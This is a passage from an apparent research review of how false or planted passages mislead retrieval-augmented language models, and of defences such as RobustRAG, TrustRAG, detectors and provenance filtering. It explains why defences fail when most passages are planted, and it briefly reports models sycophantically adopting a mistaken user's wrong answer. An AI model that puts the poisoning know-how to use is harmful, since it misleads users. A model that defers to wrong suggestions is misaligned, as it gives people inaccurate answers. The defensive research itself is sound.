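| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |

These models, all from 2024 or earlier, differed much more in how often they adopted errors than in how often they accepted corrections. Claude Opus adopted about half as many wrong answers as GPT-4o but accepted correct ones just as often. A model can resist errors and still accept corrections if it is less confident in the answers it gets wrong, because it can then keep its confident answers and give up the others. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) cites *ClashEval* for the finding that models followed outside evidence more when their prior knowledge was weak.

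Jin and colleagues asked models questions from PopQA, which includes a popularity score for each question's subject, and gave them passages that contradicted the answers they had given without any passages. The models mostly followed the passages on obscure subjects, but relied more on their own knowledge as popularity rose.

They also found that models were more likely to choose evidence that matched their own closed-book answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. The passages included a text that each model had written to support its answer. Xie and colleagues had reported the same preference.

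Jin and colleagues also found that models kept a correct answer more often when some of the passages supported it. On Natural Questions, with three false passages and no true ones, the eight models kept a correct answer only 7% to 18% of the time. With equal numbers of true and false passages, plus some irrelevant ones, they kept it 45% to 69% of the time. Both ranges leave out responses that matched neither side. The comparison can't separate the effect of the model's knowledge from that of the true passages, since both supported the same answer.

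A third result is less convincing. ChatGPT kept 51% of its wrong answers when it read correct passages, but only 18% of its correct answers when it read false ones. Jin and colleagues likened this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. The way answers were scored may be a simpler explanation. ChatGPT's closed-book answers exactly matched the reference answer on 26% of the questions, but they contained 60% of its words on average. Exact matching would therefore probably reject many answers that were correct but wordy. If the researchers sorted answers this way, ChatGPT would have appeared to keep wrong answers when it was repeating correct ones. In *ClashEval*, by contrast, models kept their own answer in only 4% to 7% of the cases where the document was right and they were wrong.

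### One edited statement and two instructions

*RAG-Stress*, the newest of these experiments, was published in October 2026 and covers fifteen systems. Zhou and colleagues first asked each system the questions without documents and kept only the ones it answered correctly. For each question, they took a passage that supported the right answer and edited one statement to support a wrong answer of the same type, such as a different city. Human annotators checked 1,000 of the edited passages and found that 88% supported the wrong answer, kept the original relation, read fluently and didn't reveal the right answer.

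Each system read the documents under each of two instructions. The strict one made the documents the main source of truth, "even if the documents appear mistaken". The permissive one told the model to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". The table shows how often each system gave the false answer and not the true one on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The rates are averages over the three positions of the false answer within the passage.

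| System | Type | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | online service | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | online service | 19.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | online service | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | online service | 22.3% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | online service | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | online service | 22.6% | 13.2% |
| HY4-Preview | online service | 29.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | small open model | 33.5% | 22.7% |
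| Gemma-2-9B | small open model | 34.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | small open model | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Mistral-7B | small open model | 42.1% | 26.4% |
| REDSearcher | search agent | 44.0% | 31.5% |
| Search-P1 | search agent | 49.0% | 39.9% |
| ZeroSearch | search agent | 49.4% | 37.4% |
| Search-R1 | search agent | 49.6% | 41.3% |

The permissive instruction reduced false answers for every system, as expected, since the instructions asked for different behaviour. The rate fell from about 20% in every position to between 8% and 9% for GPT-5.6, and from between 13% and 19% to between 3% and 8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even with permission to ignore the falsehoods, the best systems adopted some of them on questions they had just answered correctly.

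The average reduction was similar for the three types of system, at 10 to 13 percentage points. But on the log-odds scale, it was about 0.95 for the online services, 0.6 for the small open models and 0.4 for the search agents. For the online services, changing one sentence of the prompt therefore had about the same effect as removing one false passage with the illustrative weight of 1.

The search agents had the highest rates under both instructions. Developers had trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to look things up and answer from the results. Such training could teach a model to rely on documents even when it would answer correctly without them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the agents also have different underlying models from the other systems, and each system's rate covers a different set of questions.

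Allowing a model to overrule the documents could also make it reject corrections. Zhou and colleagues tested this separately on 500 TriviaQA questions with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, including questions that the models had answered incorrectly without documents. With unedited passages, Llama gave the right answer to 72.4% of those questions under the permissive instruction and 70.4% under the strict one. Qwen scored 72.9% and 73.0%. Both differences could be due to chance. On the questions the models had answered correctly without documents, the permissive instruction lowered the rate of false answers by 14.0 points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen. It therefore reduced false answers with no detectable loss of corrections, at least on trivia. The result might differ for questions about recent events or a company's internal files, where a model's own knowledge is less reliable.

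### How many passages were left unedited?

*RAG-Stress* doesn't give the number of passages in its main runs, or say how many of the unedited ones stated the true answer, so those results can't be plotted against the share of false passages. In its separate test, each context had one edited passage and three from other questions, which contained neither the true answer nor the false one. False passages therefore made up 25% of all passages but 100% of those that stated an answer.

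Under the strict instruction in that test, Llama-3-8B adopted the false answer on 64.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, and Qwen3-8B on 63.8%. In the main runs, the rates were 38.3% and 33.5%. The main contexts may often have included another passage with the true answer, which would explain much of the difference. But the separate test also used shortened passages, compressed versions of the models and a different selection of questions, so the gap is only weak evidence for this explanation. With unedited passages, the two models gave the designated false answer at most 0.3% of the time, so the edit caused nearly all of these errors.

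A comparison between English and Chinese fits the idea that prior knowledge protects a model's answers. Zhou and colleagues tested 1,000 medical exam questions in Chinese as well as the 1,000 in English. Without retrieved passages, Mistral-7B answered 541 of the English questions and 368 of the Chinese questions correctly. Under the strict instruction, false passages overturned 44.2% of its correct answers in English and 52.3% in Chinese. Qwen3-8B answered more questions correctly in Chinese, and it lost a larger share of its correct answers in English. Twelve of the fifteen systems lost a larger share in the language where they had answered fewer questions correctly without passages. For the other three, all search agents, the two shares differed by less than one percentage point.

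The questions were not translations of each other, so the Chinese exam may have differed in other ways. Still, a model that knows less about a subject is probably less sure of its correct answers, and the false passages overturned more of them.

### Do larger models move less?

Naphade concludes from GroupQA, the set of contested yes-or-no questions, that larger models hold on to their answers more firmly. The evidence is the average size of the change in the probability of "yes", which the paper calls plasticity. Naphade measured it for ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 questions, and fitted the curve

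plasticity = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097.

Plasticity falls slowly as models get larger. The fitted curve gives a plasticity of 0.180 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.147 for 8 billion and 0.119 for 70 billion. It falls by 6.5% with each doubling of size, and by about a third over a seventyfold increase. The fit explains 47% of the variation between models.

The paper's most striking comparison is much steeper, but it rests on the two doubtful figures mentioned earlier, 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. These would make the smaller model ten times as changeable. However, the fitted curve predicts about 0.12 for a 70B model, sixteen times the reported figure. Both figures are probably net changes, in which increases and decreases on different questions cancel out, because each is close to the difference between the model's average probability of "yes"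 with and without the documents.

The changed answers suggest only a modest difference between the models. With all the documents in the context, DeepSeek changed 1.4 times as many answers as Llama. Qwen3-32B changed fewer than either, although it is less than half the size of Llama. When every document opposed the model's initial answer, the rates at which DeepSeek and Llama changed their answers differed by only about five percentage points.

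The data therefore still support a weak tendency within the Llama and Qwen families, but not the tenfold difference. They also don't support the paper's claim that larger models need "exponentially stronger evidence", since Naphade didn't measure how strong the evidence had to be. Size is also only a rough indicator of how much a model knows. The online services in *RAG-Stress* adopted fewer falsehoods than the small open models, but the two groups also differ in training and age. In the experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, Qwen3-32B still gave the false answer 94% of the time after reading a fluent false passage.

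### When the prompt states how reliable a source is

A model should keep its own answer more often when the source that contradicts it is unreliable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) do this. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added one sentence to each, in which a source with a stated accuracy of 20%, 50% or 90% endorsed a plausible wrong option. The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

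Bayes' rule gives a standard for this task. Let c be the probability that the model's own answer is right and p the probability that the source is right. Assume that the two make errors independently, and that the errors of each are spread evenly over the wrong options. When they disagree, the odds that the source is right and the model wrong are

p(1 − c) / (c(1 − p)).

These odds exceed 1 only if p is greater than c, so the model should follow the source only when the source is more accurate than the model. A model that is right 80% of the time should follow a source that is right 90% of the time (odds of 2.25) and ignore one that is right 50% of the time (odds of 0.25). Any model that is right more than 20% of the time should ignore a source with 20% accuracy. Shapira and colleagues published the rates as a graph and didn't estimate each model's confidence in its answers, so their result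 shows that models respond in the right direction but not whether they respond by the right amount.

The study also suggests that resistance to suggestions is not necessarily a sign of good judgment. In a further test, Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but also harder to correct. Half of the suggestions in this test were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Prompts designed to stop models from agreeing with users also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources.

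Models may use some of the same weights to agree with a mistaken user and to accept a correction from a reliable source. Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights, out of the billions in Llama-3.1-8B, that supported agreement with a mistaken user, and set them to zero. The model then deferred less to users, but it also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same result.

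This trade-off contrasts with the results of *ClashEval*, in which Claude Opus resisted errors without rejecting corrections, and with those under the permissive instruction in *RAG-Stress*. The kind of evidence may matter, since Shapira and colleagues gave the models a bare statement that an option was right, whereas a retrieved passage usually contains details that a model can compare with what it learned in training.

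### Why no fixed rule is always best

Pham and Tran argue that neither always trusting the context nor always trusting the model can be the best rule everywhere, because the right choice depends on how often contexts are reliable.

A system's score is its number of correct answers minus its number of wrong ones, with zero for declining to answer. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly closed-book, and that this rate is the same whether the context is right or wrong. Suppose also that its wrong answers never match the context's wrong answers. Three fixed rules then give these scores per 100 questions.

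| Questions with a right context | Follow the context | Follow the model | Answer only if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −80 | 20 | 6 |
| 25 | −50 | 20 | 15 |
| 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 75 | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| 90 | 80 | 20 | 54 |

With 25 right contexts, for example, following the context gives 25 correct answers and 75 wrong ones, a score of −50. Each rule's score changes linearly with the number of right contexts. Following the model is best below 33 right contexts, answering only when the model and the context agree is best between 33 and 71, and following the context is best above 71. A system given the rate of right contexts could switch rules at these points and get the best score in every row, which no single rule does.

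Pham and Tran prove that, in the general case, if only the rate of correct contexts changes, the score of every fixed rule plotted against that rate is a straight line. The best possible score is a curve that never falls below any of these lines.

They also tested thirteen existing methods on the same questions with right and wrong contexts, using facts from Wikidata. With Qwen3.5-35B, no method did well on both. The methods that followed the context, or left the choice to the model, scored between 64 and 72 on right contexts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. Two methods that started from the model's own knowledge lost little on wrong contexts but scored only 40 and 1 on right ones.

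The size of a disagreement between a model and its context doesn't indicate which is wrong. AdaCAD, one of the methods, gives the context more weight the more the context changes the model's predictions. When Llama-3.1-8B was given a wrong context, that weight averaged 0.375 on questions the model had answered correctly without any context and 0.367 on the others. On the questions it had answered correctly, wrong contexts led the model to a wrong answer 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% of the time without it.

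Pham and Tran's system takes the rate of right contexts as a setting. When they set it to the true rate and used Qwen, the system beat the best existing method by about 26 points with a quarter of the contexts right, and by 21 points with half right. The advantage disappeared as the rate approached 100%, where following the context is already best. The setting has to be roughly correct. On *ClashEval*, where only 11% of the documents were unaltered, they had set it to 25% in advance. With Llama, the system scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the documents scored −9.5. Poor calibration on this new type of text also contributed to the low score.

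The rate in this argument is measured across questions, whereas the false share is measured across the passages in one context. If an attacker fills the contexts of one question in ten with false passages, 90% of contexts are right, but the false share is 100% in each poisoned one. If every context instead contains one false passage and four true ones, the false share is 20% for every question, and the rate of right contexts is undefined without a rule for classifying mixed contexts.

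If an attacker targets particular questions, a system set to expect 90% of contexts to be reliable would trust documents on those questions as much as on any others, even though the share of reliable contexts for them might be close to zero.

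## Can a different way of reading the passages limit the damage?

Researchers have tried to protect questions that attackers target by changing how the system reads the passages, or by filtering the passages first. Most of these methods help against one planted passage among several genuine ones. They differ in how many false passages it takes to defeat them, and in how many correct answers they lose when there is no attack.

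### Answering from each passage alone

A standard system puts all the passages into one prompt, where a false passage can change how the model interprets the others. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately, so one planted passage can corrupt only one answer. The model replies "I don't know" if a passage contains nothing relevant, and the system then combines the answers.

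The simplest way to combine the answers from separate passages is a vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, seven of which lead to the correct answer and three to "I don't know". If planted passages replace some of these, the outcome depends on which ones they replace.

| Planted passages | Correct against false votes, replacing correct passages | Correct against false votes, replacing silent passages first |
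|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 0 | 7 to 0 |
| 1 | 6 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 2 | 5 to 2 | 7 to 2 |
| 3 | 4 to 3 | 7 to 3 |
| 4 | 3 to 4 | 6 to 4 |
| 5 | 2 to 5 | 5 to 5 |

If seven of ten passages are correct and each planted passage replaces one of them, the vote still gives the correct answer after three replacements but fails after four. The false share is then only 40% of all passages, but 57% of those that state an answer. If only three of the ten were correct at the start, the vote would fail after two replacements. A planted passage also tends to be more likely than a genuine one to add a vote, because it almost always produces the false answer when the model reads it alone, while many genuine passages produce no answer.

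Xiang and colleagues use this vote for multiple-choice questions and derive a guarantee from it. Planted passages push the lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the context. If an attacker can plant k′ passages, the top k − k′ genuine passages therefore remain, and their votes are known. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. The correct answer must win if

votes for the correct answer − votes for the runner-up > k′,

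counting only the remaining genuine passages. In the example, three planted passages leave at least four correct votes and no votes for any other answer, and 4 is greater than 3. If one of the silent passages had instead produced a wrong answer, the lead could be only 3, and the attacker could force a tie by supporting that wrong answer.

### How the real method differs from a vote

Answers in free text are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are different strings. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps a keyword only if its count reaches

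μ = min(α × n, β),

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The default settings for short answers are α = 0.2 and β = 3. The model then answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passages.

This threshold can fail with fewer planted passages than it takes to defeat the vote. With seven answers, μ is 1.4, so a keyword must appear in at least two of them. One planted passage can't get a new false keyword through, but two that agree can. The final prompt lists the surviving keywords alphabetically, without their counts, so it doesn't show that five answers named Everest and two named Fuji. The model may still answer correctly, but the guarantee no longer holds. At the default settings, μ can't exceed 2 with ten passages, which rules out a guarantee against two planted passages. Higher thresholds make that guarantee possible but also discard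 more correct keywords.

A second version of the method adds up, at each step of writing the answer, the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token when it reads each passage separately. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, because no probability can exceed 1. If the leading token's total is too close to the runner-up's, the system can use the token that the model would have chosen without any passages.

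Xiang and colleagues tested these methods with ten passages from Google Search and 100 questions from each of several sets. On short-answer current-events questions from RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B with the keyword method answered 71% correctly with clean passages. With one planted passage, it was guaranteed to answer 38% correctly, whatever the passage contained. Under an attack modelled on PoisonedRAG, it answered 72% correctly, compared with 16% for a standard system. The worst possible attack would therefore leave accuracy between 38% and 72%.

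The guarantee weakened as the number of planted passages grew. It covered 71% of multiple-choice questions with one planted passage and still more than 50% with three. On short-answer questions, coverage fell to zero when five of the ten passages were corrupted. Coverage was also lower when an attacker could alter existing passages instead of inserting new ones. With a single altered passage, it was 59% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 71% for an inserted one. An attacker who alters passages can corrupt the most useful one, while inserted passages only push out the lowest-ranked.

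These percentages describe a set of questions. A user can't judge from them whether a particular answer is safe, because calculating them requires the clean passages and the correct answer.

Reading passages separately also makes it harder to combine facts. In tests by Zhou, Lee and colleagues on Mistral-Nemo-12B, RobustRAG lowered accuracy without planted passages by 12 percentage points on Natural Questions, 10 on MS MARCO and 24 on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article. Putting passages into small groups lets the model combine some facts again but weakens the protection. Ten passages in groups of up to three make four groups, so two planted passages can corrupt half of them.

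A later method, *ReliabilityRAG*, also offers guarantees against a limited number of corrupted documents, but prioritizes documents rated as more reliable. This could let a few reliable documents outweigh a larger number of false ones. An attacker who got a high rating for a planted document would gain the same advantage.

### Letting the passages argue

MADAM-RAG, the debate method that Wang and colleagues proposed along with their RAMDocs dataset, also separates the documents. It gives each one to its own agent, a copy of the same language model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, combines all the answers into one and explains it. Each agent then sees the combined answer and may revise its own. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer.

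This arrangement suits questions with several valid answers better than a vote does. If the documents give birth years for two people named Michael Jordan, the aggregator can report both years, whereas a vote would drop the one that fewer documents support.

The table compares the method with putting all the documents in one prompt. FaithEval is a set of questions with one correct answer and conflicting documents.

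| Model | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, debate | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The gains are 16 to 19 points on FaithEval but only 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs, where all three models still fail on about two thirds or more of the questions.

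On FaithEval, the rounds of debate after the first added 5.3 points of Llama's 15.8-point gain. About two thirds of the gain came from reading the documents separately and combining the answers once. The extra rounds also require more computation. A RAMDocs question has 5.5 documents on average, so three full rounds take about 20 calls to the model instead of one.

MADAM-RAG has no known safe limit on the number of false documents. Its aggregator is a language model that reads conflicting answers, so it may be open to the same influences as a model that reads conflicting passages. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell in the earlier test that added as many as three false documents to two correct ones.

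### Why outlier detectors fail when most passages are false

A system can also try to detect the attack first, rather than change how the model reads. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that use only the retrieval scores, which measure how closely each passage matches the question. One detector used the gap between scores and another used their spread. They set each detector's threshold so that it would flag about 1% of clean contexts, and had the system decline to answer whenever the detector flagged a context.

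On HotpotQA with one planted passage, both detectors caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the target. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, one detector caught 32 of 64 and the other caught 36, but with five they caught only 1 of 92. The gap detector also failed with five planted passages when Mistral-7B answered the questions. On HotpotQA, it went from catching 78 of 80 to catching none of 100.

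A few invented scores illustrate the problem.

| Context | Scores of the five passages | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.2, 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.2 |
| One planted | 1.9, 1.2, 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Five planted | 1.9, 1.9, 1.8, 1.8, 1.7 | 0.2 |

An attacker writes a planted passage to match the question unusually well, so a single one stands out from the genuine passages. When all five passages are planted, none stands out. Their match scores have the same spread as those in the clean context, although every score is much higher. A detector could check the level of the scores instead of the spread, but genuine passages might also score high when many pages answer the question directly.

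Planted passages become easier to detect in another way as their number grows, because passages written for the same false answer resemble one another. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports measurements on 900 contexts from three attacks and three datasets. In 896 of them, the planted passages were closer in meaning to each other than to the genuine ones, and in 862 a clustering algorithm put all the retrieved planted passages in one group. The pattern became clearer with more planted passages, but it cannot appear when there is only one.

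### TrustRAG and the model's own knowledge

The six-step curve described earlier comes from Zhou, Lee and colleagues' tests of TrustRAG, a defence with a separate stage for each situation. The first stage divides the passages into two clusters by meaning and removes a cluster whose members are suspiciously similar. It also checks how many words the passages share, to avoid discarding genuine passages grouped with a single planted one. In the second stage, the model writes down relevant information from its training and compares it with the remaining passages. It then sets aside conflicting or irrelevant passages and chooses whether to base its final answer on the information from its training or on the passages.

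The table gives Zhou, Lee and colleagues' results for Mistral-Nemo-12B on HotpotQA, with one planted passage.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, one planted | Target answers, one planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 28% | 68% |
| RobustRAG | 54% | 51% | 27% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 74% | 38% | 54% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 78% | 74% | 13% |

Clustering alone does little against a single false passage. Most of the protection comes from the second stage, which uses the model's own knowledge.

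Dahal and Xiong tested adapted versions of several defences with Llama-3-8B, so their results don't necessarily apply to the originals. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, TrustRAG reduced the number of answers that endorsed the target from 35 to 11, as classified by the judge model. Searching the answers for the target string did not show this improvement. The string appeared in 60 of 100 answers both with and without the defence, which removed it from 20 answers and introduced it in 20 others. When Dahal and Xiong read these 40 answers, they confirmed 16 of the 20 apparent successes but only 6 of the 20 apparent failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the defended model mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting it.

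The judge left 10 of the defended answers undecided. Even if all 10 endorsed the target, the total would be 21, well below 35. On Natural Questions, endorsements fell from 42 to 7.

Their version of RobustRAG's keyword method did much worse. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, its answers endorsed the target on 38% of the questions where the judge reached a decision about both defences, against 11% for TrustRAG. If they kept the original settings, the keyword threshold might explain this, because with five retrieved passages μ is at most 1, so every keyword survives. With five planted passages, the figures were 71% for the keyword method and 10% for TrustRAG.

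When all five passages are planted, no way of combining them can recover the correct answer, so the model can only answer from its own knowledge or decline. TrustRAG's limit therefore depends less on the number of false passages than on what the model knows. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues) likewise describes existing defences as unreliable when the model knows little about the retrieved content.

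The drawback is clearest on questions that a model can't answer from memory. *CamoDocs* (2026) describes a test of TrustRAG with Llama-3.1-8B on NeoQA, whose questions concern fictional events. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. Genuine documents about the same event probably resemble one another too, so the first stage may have treated their similarity as a sign of an attack.

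Dahal and Xiong couldn't establish how much TrustRAG lowers accuracy on ordinary questions with clean passages. They tested it on 200 such questions from HotpotQA, and the judge marked 29 answers correct, compared with 87 without a defence. But the judge left 147 of TrustRAG's answers undecided, so the true number of correct answers could be anywhere from 29 to 176.

### A warning that made things worse

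The simplest defence is to add a sentence to the prompt. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, endorsements of the target rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA with one planted passage. The judge had left nine of the answers given without the instruction undecided, but even if all nine endorsed the target, the total without the instruction would be only 44. On Natural Questions, endorsements rose from 42 to 55.

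This cautionary prompt did harm even with a single false passage. In *RAG-Stress*, by contrast, giving models permission to prefer their own knowledge reduced false answers in all fifteen systems. The difference may lie in the wording of the instructions. The *RAG-Stress* instruction told the model what to rely on instead, while a general warning leaves the model to decide which passage is unreliable. A planted passage written to match the question closely may look like the most reliable one. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also used different models and passages.

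### Scoring documents before answering

Another approach is to have a model grade the documents before any reach the final prompt. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this, using the same documents, answering model and context length for each. In the simplest, a model rates each document's relevance from 0 to 5, and the system keeps the highest-rated ones.

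Each of 500 trivia questions came with up to five genuine evidence passages and five generated passages supporting a plausible wrong answer, so at least half of the candidates were false. The system could pass five of these candidates to Mistral-7B. A second version replaced the generated passages with five irrelevant ones from other questions.

| Method | Assessment calls per passage | Accuracy, false passages added | Accuracy, irrelevant passages added |
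|---|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 0 | 41.6% | 71.4% |
| One relevance rating | 1 | 47.8% | 78.2% |
| One quality rating | 1 | 51.4% | 77.2% |
| Three quality ratings, averaged | 3 | 51.0% | 76.8% |

Without assessment, accuracy was about 30 points lower with false passages than with irrelevant ones. Assessment recovered 6 to 10 points with the false passages, so most of the damage remained. A passage that directly answers the question deserves a high relevance rating even if its answer is wrong, because the rating isn't designed to detect falsehood.

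Averaging three ratings was no better than using one. In the study's other tests, adding assessors that checked documents for consistency and conflict also brought no reliable further gain. Lee and colleagues did not test full debate systems, but their results are consistent with those of MADAM-RAG, where most of the improvement came from the first pass.

The experiment always used five false candidates, so it can't show at what number assessment stops working. Repeating it with one to ten false candidates would show whether a single rating protects the answer when there are fewer false passages.

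### Fewer false answers, but many refusals

A defence can reduce false answers to zero by refusing every question, so the study of UK building rules recorded correct answers and refusals as well as successful attacks. It tested three defences, alone and in every combination, against the attack on the system's graph of facts. The defence that checked the graph for values that contradicted the rules had little effect.

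The second was provenance filtering, which accepts passages only from documents on an approved list and checks that the files are unchanged. The third was answer checking, in which a separate model tests whether the cited evidence supports the answer and withholds the answer if it can't confirm that it does. The table gives results for 72 poisoned questions and 78 clean ones, counting refusals as wrong.

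| Defence | False value given, poisoned | Refused, poisoned | Correct, poisoned | Correct, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance filtering | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Answer checking | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The combination of both defences had the lowest rate of false values, but it answered fewer than half as many poisoned questions correctly as the undefended system did. The four configurations with answer checking refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions and lost 58 to 74 points of clean accuracy. In these runs the checker never found that evidence contradicted an answer. It only flagged answers as unconfirmed, including most of the correct ones.

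Provenance filtering roughly doubled the number of correct answers to poisoned questions without measurably reducing clean accuracy in the configuration used. A variant that searched the graph differently lost 32 points, so the result depends on the details of the system.

The filter admits only passages from documents on an approved list and doesn't check whether they are true. It can exclude any number of planted passages from unapproved documents, but a single false one in an approved document will get through. It can also exclude a genuine document that nobody has added to the list. One test used 20 questions that depended on a real 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance. The system answered 17 correctly when the amendment was missing from the list and 16 when it was included.

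That result shows a gap in the filter. The amendment's passages never reached the model, but its wording did, through descriptions in the graph that didn't record their source. Planted text could get past the filter in the same way.

### Choosing which questions to decline

Refusals do less harm if a system declines mainly the questions it would get wrong. The usual signal is the model's confidence, but false passages make confidence a poor guide. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu combined it with an estimate of the risk of error:

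score = (1 − α) × c − α × r.

Here c is the model's confidence and r is the estimated probability that the answer is confidently wrong. α is set to 0.5, which gives the two equal weight. A small statistical model calculates r from the confidence measures and from numerical representations of the question and documents. The system answers the questions with the highest scores and declines the rest.

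For example, an answer with 95% confidence and an estimated risk of 0.7 scores 0.125. One with 75% confidence and a risk of 0.1 scores 0.325, so the system would answer the second question before the first.

The table shows how much using this score instead of confidence alone raised accuracy on the answered questions, averaged over six models.

| Share of questions answered | Incorrect document only | Incorrect document first, correct second |
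|---|---|---|
| 75% | +7.2 points | +3.6 points |
| 50% | +20.4 points | +10.4 points |
| 25% | +33.4 points | +14.4 points |

When the only document was incorrect, making the false share 100%, declining the least confident answers lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. The combined score helped most in this condition. It therefore still worked with the number of false passages at which the other methods failed, although the system declined most questions to get the largest gains.

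The gains depend on knowing in advance what mix of correct and incorrect documents the system will retrieve, which would rarely be possible in practice. Han and colleagues trained one risk model on questions with only an incorrect document and another on questions with an incorrect document followed by a correct one, then tested each on the same kind of question. They also tested risk models that were not matched to the condition, and measured how often each model rated a confidently wrong answer as riskier than another answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With only an incorrect document, the matched model was right 72% of the time and the unmatched one 46%. With conflicting documents, the figures were 73% and 58%, and the language model's raw confidence did better than the unmatched risk model, at 66%.
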